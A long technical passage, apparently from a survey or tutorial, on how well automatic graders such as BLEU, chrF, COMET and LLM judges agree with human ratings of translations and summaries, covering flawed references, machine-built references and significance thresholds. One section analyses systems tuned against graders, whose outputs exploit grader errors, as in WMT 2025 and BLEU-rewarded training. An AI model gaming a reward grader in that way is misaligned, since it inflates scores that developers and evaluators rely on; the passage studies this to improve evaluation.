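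Most validation studies of summarization graders use news articles, which dominate the recent collections of human ratings listed by Dai and colleagues, followed by dialogue. They cite one study in which graders had correlations of 0.45 to 0.59 with human ratings on news but −0.03 to 0.11 on biomedical text. Those graders compared the summary with the source instead of a reference, so the figures don't apply to ROUGE or BERTScore, but they show how much a change of subject can affect correlation. Some graders of this kind build questions around names of people and places, which suits news better than biomedical papers.

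### Other criteria

A grader can measure one quality well and fail to measure another. Sheng and colleagues took summaries with human ratings of at least 3, shuffled their sentences, and checked how often each grader scored the original higher than the shuffled version. ROUGE, METEOR (another word-overlap grader) and BLEU did so in far fewer than half the cases, because they often gave both versions the same score. Shuffling whole sentences leaves nearly all the word sequences intact. A ROUGE score therefore provides almost no information about whether the sentences are in a sensible order, even if ROUGE correlates well with ratings of content.

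Yang and colleagues found that papers on dialogue and summarization nevertheless routinely combine BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and METEOR with human ratings of coherence, fluency and relevance, whatever the paper is about. In the 50 papers they checked by hand, only 21–36% of the mentions of a grader (depending on the annotator) stated which quality it was supposed to measure.

LLM graders can receive separate instructions for each criterion, but they don't do equally well on all of them. In 70 papers that Yang and colleagues read by hand, the median correlation with human ratings was moderately high for overall quality but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence. Results for these two criteria varied widely between studies. A correlation for overall quality is therefore poor evidence that a grader can measure fluency.

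LLMs may judge fluency better than these low figures suggest. Modern models nearly all write fluently, as the GUMSum ratings show, so range restriction probably lowers the correlation for fluency more than for overall quality. Raters may also disagree more about these criteria, which would lower the noise ceiling. Either way, a team that wants to compare models on fluency needs to validate its grader on fluency ratings of similar models.

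Studies can define the same criterion differently. Dai and colleagues compare two definitions of consistency. The first requires the facts in a summary to match the article, and the second does the same but excludes personal and social statements. A summary can pass under one definition and fail under the other, so a grader validated on "consistency" in one study may not measure consistency as another study defines it.

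### New kinds of error

A validation study can only test how a grader handles errors that occur in the study's outputs. In WMT's 2025 study, some systems translated into the wrong language, dialect or script. They often produced Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, and Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. The automatic graders that WMT used to choose systems for human evaluation had not flagged any major problem.

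In the test on catastrophic translations mentioned earlier (those scored below 10 out of 100), Lavie and colleagues set each grader's threshold to maximize its F1 on these same translations, so the F1 scores are somewhat higher than they would be in use. The table shows these scores in percent. It includes Icelandic, where wrong-language output was not a major problem, for comparison.

| | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Icelandic |
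|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 98 | 78 | 86 | 46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 | 54 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 | 49 |
| MetricX-25, with reference | 79 | 47 | 51 | 44 |
| BERTScore | 84 | 51 | 50 | 36 |
| COMET-22 | 79 | 30 | 42 | 44 |
| chrF | 80 | 36 | 17 | 41 |

The second rater clearly beat these graders in the first three languages, but not in Icelandic. The high scores for Arabic are less impressive because about 60% of those translations were in the wrong variety, so a grader that called every translation catastrophic would get an F1 of about 75%.

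For Serbian, chrF's 17% is puzzling, because a translation in Latin letters shares almost no characters with a Cyrillic reference and should score very low. The raters may not have considered every Latin-script translation catastrophic, since Serbian readers know both alphabets. chrF would then have flagged many translations that people accepted. LLM graders could read either script, which may be why they did much better.

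The averages showed none of this. In the same study, ChrF beat GPT-4.1 on single outputs, but GPT-4.1 was far better at finding the worst Serbian translations. Trained graders also tend to learn which languages usually have poor translations, so they may give a text a low score because of its language rather than anything in the text itself.

Researchers can test for errors that are rare or absent in ordinary samples by creating them deliberately, as Sheng and colleagues did with shuffled sentences. WMT's challenge sets do this for translation, and in 2025 they showed that graders still score fluent text with irrelevant content too highly and have systematic gender biases. Such tests only cover errors that somebody has thought of, so it also helps to have people read a few outputs from every new system before trusting its score. For a known problem like the wrong alphabet, a few lines of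 code that check which alphabet the output uses are more reliable than any of these graders.

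## When the reference answer is incomplete, wrong or worse than the output

Some grading mistakes come from the reference itself. In the medicine example, the reference was "Take one tablet every morning before food for ten days". BLEU gave 0 to a correct answer in different words, because one reference covers only one of many good answers. If the reference had mistakenly had "after food", the wrong answer would match it exactly and score 1, while the correct answer with "before food" would score 0.66. If the reference had ended at "before food", an answer that also included "for ten days" would be more helpful than the reference but would score only 0.64.

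### One reference among many good answers

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn showed in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006) that BLEU gives the same score to translations of very different quality, and low scores to good translations that use different words from the references.

Their first example is a machine translation of a news sentence with 18 words and punctuation marks, which form 17 neighboring pairs. Ten of these pairs occur in the references. Cutting the sentence at the other seven pairs gives eight pieces, which can be shuffled without losing any matching pairs. The pieces can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders, all with a similar BLEU score. One of them starts "which will he was, when taken Appeared calm to the American plane". In general, a translation of length $k$ with $b$ matching pairs has $(k-b)!$ such orders.

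No real system produces such scrambles, and the number of possible orders falls as translations get closer to the references. But in a 2005 evaluation of Arabic–English translation by NIST, the US standards agency, BLEU ranked a real entry sixth of seven, while people ranked it first. One of the entry's sentences had "will not attend" where a reference had "would boycott". The two phrases mean the same, but BLEU doesn't count them as a match.

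English speakers had edited the machine's output in that entry. The other six were similar statistical systems, most of them tuned for high BLEU scores. Without the edited entry, the correlation between BLEU and ratings of adequacy rises from 0.37 to 0.93. Callison-Burch and colleagues conclude that a better BLEU score is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a better translation, and that BLEU may be valid only for comparing similar systems.

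The choice of reference can also change the ranking of systems. *References Matter*, the 2025 study of summaries, randomly picked one human-written reference per article, ranked the systems, and repeated this 100 times. With BLEU and ROUGE, the rankings from different references were only weakly to moderately correlated, and some pairs were negatively correlated. The graders BERTScore, METEOR and BLEURT were more stable on SummEval, which had 20 systems. When ROUGE used the best match among several references, it needed five to ten to be as stable as BERTScore was with one.

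On SummEval, even human summaries averaged only about 29 out of 100 on one version of ROUGE when scored against the other human summaries. On another version, the highest- and lowest-scoring human summaries of the same article were about 35 points apart on average, while the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring systems' summaries was under 20. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable because they come from different sets of references, but a difference of a few ROUGE points is clearly weak evidence about the quality of a single summary.

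### How common errors in references are

WMT's expert raters have often marked errors in the human reference translations, just as they do in system outputs. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) compiled the raters' marks for nine combinations of year and language pair from 2022 to 2024. Depending on the combination, 19% to 87% of the references contained at least one marked error. In 2024, the range was 19% to 48%.

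The two highest figures, both about 87%, are partly due to thorough raters, who also marked unusually many errors in the machine translations of those two datasets. Many of the errors were also harmless matters of style and fluency, which raters almost never called major.

References for summaries can be worse, especially when researchers collect them automatically from websites. Gigant, Guinaudeau and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems*, cite a finding that 76.9% of the references in XSum, a collection of news summaries, contain at least one word that the article doesn't support. This may be one reason BERTScore was useless for judging the factual consistency of XSum summaries in the tests described earlier, since a factual summary can't match invented details in the reference.

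### Planting errors in references

Kim and colleagues also planted errors in references to test how they affect graders' scores. They took 705 English texts with human-corrected translations into German, Chinese and Korean, and made seven kinds of corrupted reference. Each grader scored the same machine translation twice, once against the clean reference and once against the corrupted one. The violation rate is the percentage of cases in which the corrupted reference led to a higher score.

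| Planted error | Change to the reference | chrF | BERTScore | UniTE | XCOMET | MetricX-24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor noise | Typing errors | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Source copy | Some words left in English | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong language | A translation into a third language | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 14 |
| Unaligned sentence | A neighboring passage instead | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Content addition | A neighboring passage added | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
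| Polarity flip | The main statement negated, or a negation removed | 6 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Entity swap | Names replaced | 98 | 95 | 65 | 27 | 23 |

The last three graders learned from human ratings. Violation rates are low except for the name swaps, but a low rate doesn't mean that the scores are right. A good translation deserves the same score whether or not its reference contains typing errors, yet chrF took about 20 points off the translation when the reference had them. The measure counts that drop as a success, so chrF's violation rate for typing errors is 0%.

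For the same reason, the trained graders' higher rates for the wrong language may not be a weakness. MetricX-24 changed its score by only 0.8 points on a 25-point scale when the reference was in a third language, and by 7.1 points when it was a neighboring passage. A Spanish translation still has the right meaning, so a multilingual grader can reasonably use it to check a German one.

The size of chrF's change also had little to do with how serious the error was. Reversing the meaning of the reference lowered the translation's score by 5 points, and adding an extra passage lowered it by 13.

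Planted errors did less harm to rankings of whole systems. Kim and colleagues ranked nine translation systems (36 pairs) with both clean and corrupted references. For five of the seven kinds of error, at most two pairs changed order. References in the wrong language reversed three or four pairs for the trained graders, and swapped names reversed up to eight. The small effect of most errors is plausible because every system loses points when its translations are compared with the same bad references.

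### Why the name-swap result is doubtful

Kim and colleagues' main conclusion is that no grader detects a wrong name in a reference, but the figures behind it look wrong. Changing a name in a reference can remove matches with a translation but will rarely add any, so an overlap grader's score should stay the same or fall slightly. The score from chrF, an overlap grader, rose by an average of 43 points on a 100-point scale.

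The size of the rise suggests that the "reference" was almost identical to the translation being scored. References in a third language lowered chrF by 40 points, and chrF can't go below 0, so the translations must have averaged at least 40 against the clean references. With the fewest names swapped, chrF rose by 49 points. If the texts with names were otherwise typical, this puts the average near 90, whereas two error-free human translations of the same texts averaged 60 against each other in another of the paper's tests.

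The rise also shrank, from 49 points to 43 and then 33, as the number of swapped names increased. Both patterns would make sense if the names had been swapped in a text very close to the scored translation instead of in the clean reference. The paper's example also fits this explanation. Its clean reference is a German sentence about four hours of battery life and contains no name, while the "swapped" version is worded differently and begins with the surname Weber.

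Kim and colleagues don't say which system's translations they scored, so this remains a guess. But until someone checks the items, the name-swap figures and the ranking changes that go with them are poor evidence about names. A proper test would change one name in the clean reference and nothing else.

Kim and colleagues also tested references with natural errors. WMT had two human references for English–German in 2024, so they scored one against the other, using 288 translations in which raters had found no errors. chrF averaged 59.9 when the other reference was also clean and 52.2 when it had errors. But CometKiwi, a grader that doesn't use the reference, also gave lower scores in the second group, and its drop was larger relative to the spread of its scores, so the texts with flawed references were probably harder to begin with.

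The reported correlation between chrF and human ratings also turned negative in the second group. This is hard to interpret, because 288 translations without a marked error should all have the same human score.

### Outputs better than the reference

A grader that measures similarity gives its highest score to a copy of the reference. If a system translates better than the person who wrote the reference, its improvements lower its score because they differ from the reference.

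In WMT's expert ratings for 2022 and 2023, the human reference came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024, it did not come first in any of the three pairs. It placed second of 15 for Japanese–Chinese and eighth of 15 for English–Spanish, and the two English–German references placed sixth and ninth of 19.

But the gaps were small. The best system beat the best reference by 0.13 to 0.43 points per translation, on a scale that deducts a full point for one minor error. Its lead is probably also somewhat inflated, because it was picked for having the best of more than a dozen noisy averages. A year later, Lavie and colleagues found the reference alone in the top group for five language pairs, including English to Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese. So Kim and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the human reference is no longer the best translation available, since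 that depends on the language and on who wrote the reference.

In *References Matter*, raters scored nine summaries of each document, four by language models and five human references, without knowing which were which. Claude 3.5's summaries scored at least as high as the human ones on all four criteria, but Llama 3's scored lower than the human ones on factual consistency (4.14 out of 5, against 4.48). Raters picked Claude's summary as the best of the nine 17% of the time, and a given human reference 9% of the time.

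Lavie and colleagues also tested how much reference quality matters by comparing the five language pairs in which the reference alone ranked first with three in which it ranked around the middle or lower (English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German). The table shows how agreement with human rankings of systems differed between the two groups.

| Grader | Reads a reference | Change |
|---|---|---|
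| YiSi-1 | yes | −0.163 |
| chrF | yes | −0.152 |
| BLEU | yes | −0.151 |
| BERTScore | yes | −0.148 |
| COMET-22 | yes | −0.043 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.030 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | no | +0.137 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | +0.199 |
| Command R7B | no | +0.201 |

The LLM graders at the bottom can't have gained from worse references, because they don't use references. They probably did better because models are trained on far more Russian, Chinese and German than Icelandic or Estonian. That doesn't explain why agreement fell for chrF and BLEU.

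Their fall could instead be due partly to better systems, which make a reference rank lower and are harder to tell apart. But GPT-4.1 did only slightly worse on the second group, so poor references probably account for much of the drop. COMET-22, which also reads the source text, was much less affected. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only eight language pairs.

### Paying for more or better references

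Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, measured how reference quality affects graders' correlation with human ratings. They used four Czech translations of 160 English news segments: two from ordinary agencies, one from a high-quality agency, and one from translation scholars who aimed for the best possible result. The table shows the Kendall correlation with human ratings of single translations, averaged over six graders, including BLEU, chrF and COMET-22. Zouhar and Bojar assumed the costs, and the totals in the last two rows follow from them.

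| Reference | Cost per text | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agency 1 | 1 | 0.129 |
| Ordinary agency 2 | 1 | 0.141 |
| High-quality agency | 2 | 0.154 |
| Translation scholars | 3 | 0.147 |
| The last two, scores averaged | 5 | 0.159 |
| All four, scores averaged | 7 | 0.166 |

The most expensive reference was less useful than a cheaper one. The scholars often rearranged sentences to sound natural in Czech, so their translations were harder to match with the more literal machine translations of 2020. Zouhar and Bojar expect such references to work better with language models, which write more naturally. The gap between 0.154 and 0.147 could also be chance, since there were only 160 segments.

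The worst reference seems to have been largely an edited version of one competing system's output. WMT's 2026 test may have the same problem, because some of its references are corrected machine translations. But editing a human reference usually helped a little, even when the editors were not professionals.

Additional references improved the correlations until there were about seven per text. A team with a fixed budget could instead translate more texts once each. Zouhar and Bojar cite an older result that 3,000 sentences with one reference work about as well as 100 to 200 sentences with six or seven. More references can create false matches. Callison-Burch and colleagues point out that an output can earn credit for both "carry" and "take", from two different references, when the source has only one such verb. As noted earlier, extra references did not improve correlations for summaries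 by modern language models.

### Letting machines write the references

Machine-built references cost much less. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) made them for 16 language pairs in WMT's 2026 test, including ten that had no human reference. Seven models translated 3,277 documents with various prompts, three reference-free graders scored the translations, and a program picked one translation per document.

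The first version of this program often picked texts in the wrong language. A language detector flagged 154 of its choices, but nine of these were Indonesian texts misclassified as Malay. Of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian, because the reference-free graders scored fluent Russian above correct Kazakh. Subtracting points for the wrong language solved the problem.

The finished machine-built references worked about as well as human ones for ranking systems with chrF. On 1,363 segments that also had a human translation written from scratch, chrF's ranking of 30 systems had a Kendall correlation with the human ranking of 0.83 with the machine-built references and 0.82 with the human ones. Kanojia and colleagues did not test this with other graders or on the ten language pairs without human references.

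The references varied in quality, though. On a 100-point scale, human raters put those the program had chosen from a frontier model within two points of the strongest systems, while those from a smaller model specialized in translation were 14 to 17 points worse.

The references were also biased toward the models that wrote them. GPT-5.5, which supplied 23% of the references, got the highest chrF score but ranked only eighth in the human ratings. A team shouldn't use machine-built references to judge the models that wrote them, or should at least leave out each model's own references when scoring it.

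### Grading without a reference

Dropping the reference removes all three problems and saves the work of writing one, but it also discards useful information. In WMT's 2025 study, reference-based graders did best on single outputs, and references also helped the same graders rank systems. Adding references raised MetricX-25's agreement with people from 0.681 to 0.727, and TASER's from 0.833 to 0.846.

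How much a reference adds depends on its quality. In Zouhar and Bojar's test, an older version of COMET that used no reference had a correlation of 0.171 with human ratings. The reference-based version reached 0.172 with the worst reference and 0.185 with the best. The worst reference added almost nothing, at least for a grader that can read the source.

References also protect against some gross errors. A grader that compared the wording of the Russian texts with that of a Kazakh reference would almost certainly have scored them low.

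*Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) argues for a compromise in which the grader judges a translation mainly against the source and treats the reference as extra evidence. It finds that existing graders that use both rely much more on the reference than on the source. A grader given the source text can therefore still underrate a good translation when the reference is bad.

A simpler compromise is to add a reference-based score to a reference-free one. Gigant and colleagues tried this on three collections of summaries and measured how well each score ranked the systems by relevance (how much of the important content a summary covers).

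| Grader | News | Scientific papers | Government reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| LLM grader without a reference | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Both added together | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The combined score was best on two collections and close to the best on the third. The collections of papers and reports each had only 12 systems and 18 documents, so the differences there could easily be due to chance. In another test, Gigant and colleagues gradually replaced the references with random sentences from the source document. This lowered ROUGE-1's correlation with human ratings, and adding a simple reference-free score reduced the loss.

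Although adding scores can hide a bad reference, comparing them can help find it. Kim and colleagues looked at the gap between a trained grader's score with a reference and the score from its reference-free version. When the corruption was untranslated words or a neighboring passage, a randomly chosen corrupted reference had a larger gap than a randomly chosen clean one 85–88% of the time. A team could use this gap to decide which references a person should check first, though subtler errors may not produce a noticeable one.

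## What happens when systems are tuned to the grader

Developers use graders to improve systems as well as to compare them. In the simplest method, selection, a system writes many answers to one question and the developers keep the one with the highest score. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which LLM graders compare every pair of candidate translations and vote for the best. Developers can also use the score as a reward in training, so that the system learns to write answers that score higher.

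A validation study measures a grader's errors on ordinary outputs. Selecting or training systems by the grader's scores favors outputs that the grader overrates, so its errors no longer average out.

### How much of a higher score is real

Suppose a grader's score $S$ for an answer is the answer's true quality $Q$ plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. If the error averages zero, the correlation between score and quality is

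$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,Q)}{\sigma_S\,\sigma_Q} = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_S\,\sigma_Q} = \frac{\sigma_Q}{\sigma_S}.$$

The best prediction of quality from the score is a straight line with slope $\mathrm{Cov}(S,Q)/\sigma_S^2 = \sigma_Q^2/\sigma_S^2 = r^2$. With $\mu$ for the average quality,

$$E[Q \mid S=s] = \mu + r^2(s-\mu).$$

An answer that scores 10 points above average is therefore only $10r^2$ points better in quality, on average. With a correlation of 0.7, 49% of the gain in score is quality and 51% is error. The table assumes this correlation and a standard deviation of 10 points for quality.

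| Answers to choose from | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Gain in quality with a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 22.0 | 10.8 | 15.4 |
| 100 | 35.8 | 17.6 | 25.1 |
| 1,000 | 46.3 | 22.7 | 32.4 |

Selection here achieves 70% of the improvement that a perfect grader would. But if the same grader then compares the result with another system, it can rank them wrongly. Suppose a rival's ordinary answers are 20 points better than this system's. If this system submits the answer the grader scores highest out of 100, the grader puts it about 16 points ahead of the rival, although it is really 2.4 points worse. Testing on more questions won't help, because selection favours answers that the grader overrates on every question.

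The $r$ in this formula is the correlation between the grader's score and true quality among answers to the same question, which can be much lower than the correlation over answers pooled across questions. If the correlation within a question is 0.3, only 9% of the gain in score is a gain in true quality.

### Rare errors and training

Very large errors almost never happen when errors are normally distributed. Real graders' errors may have heavier tails, meaning the graders occasionally get an answer badly wrong. Suppose the grader above also gives 100 extra points to one answer in 1,000, regardless of its quality. This lowers the correlation only from 0.70 to 0.68, and a validation study with 200 answers has an 82% chance of including none of these answers.

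Beyond a certain point, choosing from more answers makes the result worse, because one of these errors is more likely to be among them. Among 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the extra points, and that answer will almost always get the highest score. The average gain in quality is about 10 points when choosing from 1,000 answers, compared with 16 when choosing from 100.

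Training can do more damage, because it changes what the system writes. If an odd answer earns a high reward once, training makes similar answers more common, so an error that never occurred in the validation study can end up in most of the outputs. LLM graders are vulnerable too, since they give high scores to some texts that aren't good answers. The 49% in the simple case is therefore optimistic for a system trained against its grader.

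### Tuned systems in WMT's 2025 study

Some of the translation systems in WMT's 2025 study had been tuned to automatic graders. Lavie and colleagues recomputed the system-level agreement using only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, mainly general-purpose LLMs and public translation services.

| Grader | Family | All systems | Without likely tuned systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | trained on ratings | 0.709 | 0.770 |
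| MetricX-25 | trained on ratings | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Translation-only sentinel | trained on ratings | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| chrF | overlap | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| YiSi-1 | embeddings | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| GPT-4.1 | LLM grader | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| TASER with o3 and a reference | LLM grader | 0.846 | 0.840 |
| Command R7B | LLM grader | 0.568 | 0.478 |

COMET-22 trailed chrF by 0.080 across all systems, but by only 0.016 when the systems that were likely tuned were excluded. So tuning may explain much of why chrF, a far simpler grader, beat COMET-22 at ranking systems that year.

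This comparison is observational, because removing systems also changes how hard the remaining ones are to rank. Command R7B's agreement fell by 0.090, a larger change than COMET-22's rise, and tuning doesn't explain a fall. The sentinel gained the most, although developers had little reason to tune to a grader that isn't given the source text. The sentinel may have gained because trained graders learned similar preferences from similar human ratings, so a system tuned to one also scores higher on the others.

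Tuning is still the most likely explanation for the overall pattern. The trained graders that read the translation all gained, while the overlap graders and the best LLM graders hardly changed. A cleaner test would have people rate the same system before and after tuning.

### The automatic ranking and the human ranking

WMT published an automatic ranking of the 2025 translation systems before the human ratings were ready. For most languages, the ranking combined two LLM graders, based on GPT-4.1 and Command A, with three trained graders, MetricX-24, XCOMET and CometKiwi. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that the ranking might favor systems that had used such graders in training or to choose their translations.

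Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, came first in the WMT25 automatic ranking for 15 of the 16 language pairs that people also rated. In the human ratings, reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), it shared first place for only two pairs, English–Italian and English–Korean. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top human-rated group for 14 pairs.

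The table shows some of the largest moves. Human ranks are given as ranges where the differences between neighboring systems were not statistically significant. The human ranking also includes the human translation as an entry.

| Language pair | System | Automatic rank | Human rank | Human score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Japanese | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 |
| English–Japanese | In2x | 2 | 9–16 | 77.8 |
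| English–Japanese | Mistral Medium | 10 | 2–5 | 84.8 |
| English–Russian | Claude 4 | 12 | 3–5 | 75.9 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | Command A | 15 | 3 | 74.0 |

The Arabic result is dramatic but weak evidence about tuning, since many systems lost nearly all their points for writing the wrong variety of Arabic. Japanese is a better example. Shy-hunyuan-MT's developers used two graders as training rewards: a larger version of XCOMET, and DeepSeek V3 prompted in the same way as the ranking's two LLM graders. In2x used minimum Bayes risk decoding, which generates many translations and keeps the one that a grader scores as most similar to the rest. Eleven of the 36 teams reported using this method.

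The individual graders' scores also suggest tuning. For English–Czech, all three trained graders put Shy-hunyuan-MT ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both LLM graders put Gemini ahead, one by only 0.1 points, and so did the human raters (88.7 to 87.1). The five graders were combined to reduce the bias, but three of them favored the tuned system.

Something similar had happened at WMT in 2024, when a system that used COMET to choose its translations led the automatic ranking in every language but not the human ranking.

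Tuning did not necessarily make the translations worse. Shy-hunyuan-MT was the best small open model for 10 language pairs, and raters placed it second overall for Czech and Russian. Algharb, which also used graders to choose its translations, was fourth in the automatic ranking for English–Chinese but first in the human ranking. These results fit the simple model above, in which selection improves the translations but the grader overestimates the improvement.

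### Training with a reference-based reward

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU as the reward for training language models to follow instructions. The paper first validated BLEU against users' preferences on about 900 pairs of chatbot answers. With five references written by other language models, BLEU picked the preferred answer 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always picking the longer answer. A reward model (a grader trained on human preferences) did a few points better than BLEU.

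The team then trained three models on the 5,000 prompts where the untrained model had scored lowest on BLEU. People wrote about 45% of the references in the prompt pool. The next table gives average scores on four benchmarks, graded by GPT-4.1 mini.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
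| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU as the reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU did surprisingly well given how little it measures. The gains are more convincing than a rise in BLEU would have been, because a different grader measured them.

The human evidence is weaker. Two of the paper's authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, without knowing which was which. One judged the BLEU-trained answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. The second person preferred the reward-model-trained answer in 57 pairs, and the other 63 were either ties or wins for BLEU. If more than six were ties, this person preferred the reward-model-trained answer more often than the BLEU-trained one. On pairs where both people had a clear preference, their kappa was only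 0.34.

The BLEU-trained Qwen models began 27% and 52% of their answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contain the word. Chang and colleagues think that training amplified an existing tendency and that the models weren't exploiting BLEU, since the word would rarely match the references. The reward-model versions showed a similar tendency to begin with "Sure!". The team removed these openings before the human comparison, so the human ratings don't reflect them.

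The BLEU reward and answer quality did not visibly diverge in this experiment. One likely reason is that each prompt has its own reference, which the model can't see, so no single trick raises BLEU on every prompt. The training was also short, with one pass through the 5,000 prompts. Chang and colleagues cite earlier attempts to train on BLEU that led to unstable training and worse text.

The experiment is also one of the few to test whether a better validation result leads to better training. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B with references from several language models. Across these sets of references, the correlation between BLEU's agreement with people and the trained model's benchmark score was 0.34. With so few sets, this is weak evidence either way.

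Tuning to a grader that doesn't use references can also bring real gains. In *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2025) tuned translation models to such a grader, and human evaluation confirmed the improvement.

### Checking a tuned system

Lavie and colleagues advise against evaluating a system with any grader that played a part in its training. The alternative is a held-out grader, which the developers used for neither training nor selection. In the best-of-100 example, the first grader's score rose by 35.8 points, of which 17.6 were a real gain in quality and 18.3 were error. If a second grader's errors were completely independent of the first's, its score would rise by only the 17.6 points of real gain, on average. If the two graders' errors are equally large and have a correlation of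 0.5, half of the first grader's error carries over, and the second grader's score rises by 26.7 points.

A held-out grader should therefore be of a different kind, since two graders trained on the same ratings probably share many errors. The WMT results support this, because chrF and GPT-4.1 were hardly affected by the tuned systems. But a different kind of grader can still be wrong. For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the automatic ranking used only chrF++, a variant of chrF. For Bhojpuri, it put Shy-hunyuan-MT 21st of 35, and the human raters put it last of the 19 entries they saw. For Maasai, it put the same system first, while raters put it sixth. (No Maasai translation, including the human one, averaged even 10 points out of 100.)

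*North Small Translate* (2026), a report on Cohere's translation model, similarly sets aside XCOMET and MetricX because they no longer agree well with human ratings. Instead, it has GPT-5.6 Sol judge adequacy and fluency separately, without a reference. This avoids those trained graders' errors but would be a weaker check on a system that had learned from another LLM grader.

Fresh human ratings of the tuned system's outputs are the more reliable check. In 2025, WMT could not afford human ratings for every system, so it used the automatic ranking to choose about 18 per language pair for people to rate. The rest kept their automatic rank as the official result. A tuned system could therefore displace a better one from the human evaluation, and the human ratings could not correct the mistake because they did not cover the displaced system. Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared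 task* that people would rate all the systems in 2026.

A smaller team can have people rate answers from the tuned and untuned versions to the same questions, without telling them which is which. If the grader's score rose by 36 points and the ratings by 18 on the same scale, half of the apparent gain is real, and the team can use the ratings to correct the score. The human comparison in *BLEUBERI* could not measure how much of the gain was real, because both models had already been tuned. Repeating the ratings during training also helps, because an exploit that was rare at first can spread quickly once the system is rewarded for it.

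## Using human ratings to correct the grader instead of only approving it

Suppose translation system A scores 1.5 BLEU points higher than system B on the same texts, and a team wants to know whether people would also rate A higher. A correlation from a past validation study can't answer this, because it describes how well BLEU ordered a set of other systems, not what a 1.5-point gap means. The team can look up how gaps of that size have compared with human ratings before, or it can have people rate some of the outputs from A and B and use those ratings to correct the grader.

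### How large a gap has to be

The first option can use the thresholds mentioned earlier, which Lavie and colleagues estimated from the 2025 WMT data. A difference of 0.87 BLEU points has an 80% chance of being significant, but it takes a difference of 3.0 points to have the same chance of a significant difference in human ratings.

To find the human threshold, they tested every pair of systems for a significant difference in human scores (p below 0.05). They then fitted a non-decreasing curve that gives the probability of such a difference for each size of BLEU gap. The threshold is the gap at which the curve reaches 80%. They found the lower threshold the same way, but with significance tests on BLEU scores.

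A significant BLEU gap means that A would probably beat B on BLEU again with another set of similar texts. The team's gap of 1.5 points is above the first threshold and below the second, so A's lead on BLEU is probably repeatable, but the chance that people would see a significant difference is under 80%. Other graders show the same pattern:

| Grader | Gap for significance on the grader | Gap for significance in human ratings | Ratio |
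|---|---|---|---|
| GEMBA-v2 | 0.71 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| TASER with a reference | 1.1 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 | 4.1 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| MetricX-25 with a reference | 0.52 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.0013 | 0.0078 | 6.0 |

(The ratio doesn't rank the graders by quality. A grader with less random noise in its scores has a lower first threshold, which raises the ratio.)

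The thresholds come from 14 pooled language pairs and depend on how many ratings WMT collected, since more ratings would make smaller human differences significant. They also depend on which systems took part. BLEU's biases probably affect two versions of one model in mostly the same way, so a smaller gap may be enough for them, while a model tuned on BLEU would need a larger one. Lavie and colleagues warn against using the thresholds to justify skipping significance tests or human evaluation.

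### False acceptances and false rejections

A threshold can lead a team to accept a change that people don't find significantly better (a false acceptance) or to reject one that they do (a false rejection). Mathur and colleagues counted both kinds of error over all 1,362 pairs of systems in WMT's 2019 study.

| BLEU gap | What the human ratings showed |
|---|---|
| Not significant | One system was significantly better in half of the pairs |
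| Significant, up to 3 points | No significant difference in more than half of the pairs |
| 3 to 5 points | No significant difference in about a quarter of the pairs |

The last row fits the 2025 threshold fairly well, even though the systems, languages and rating methods had all changed.

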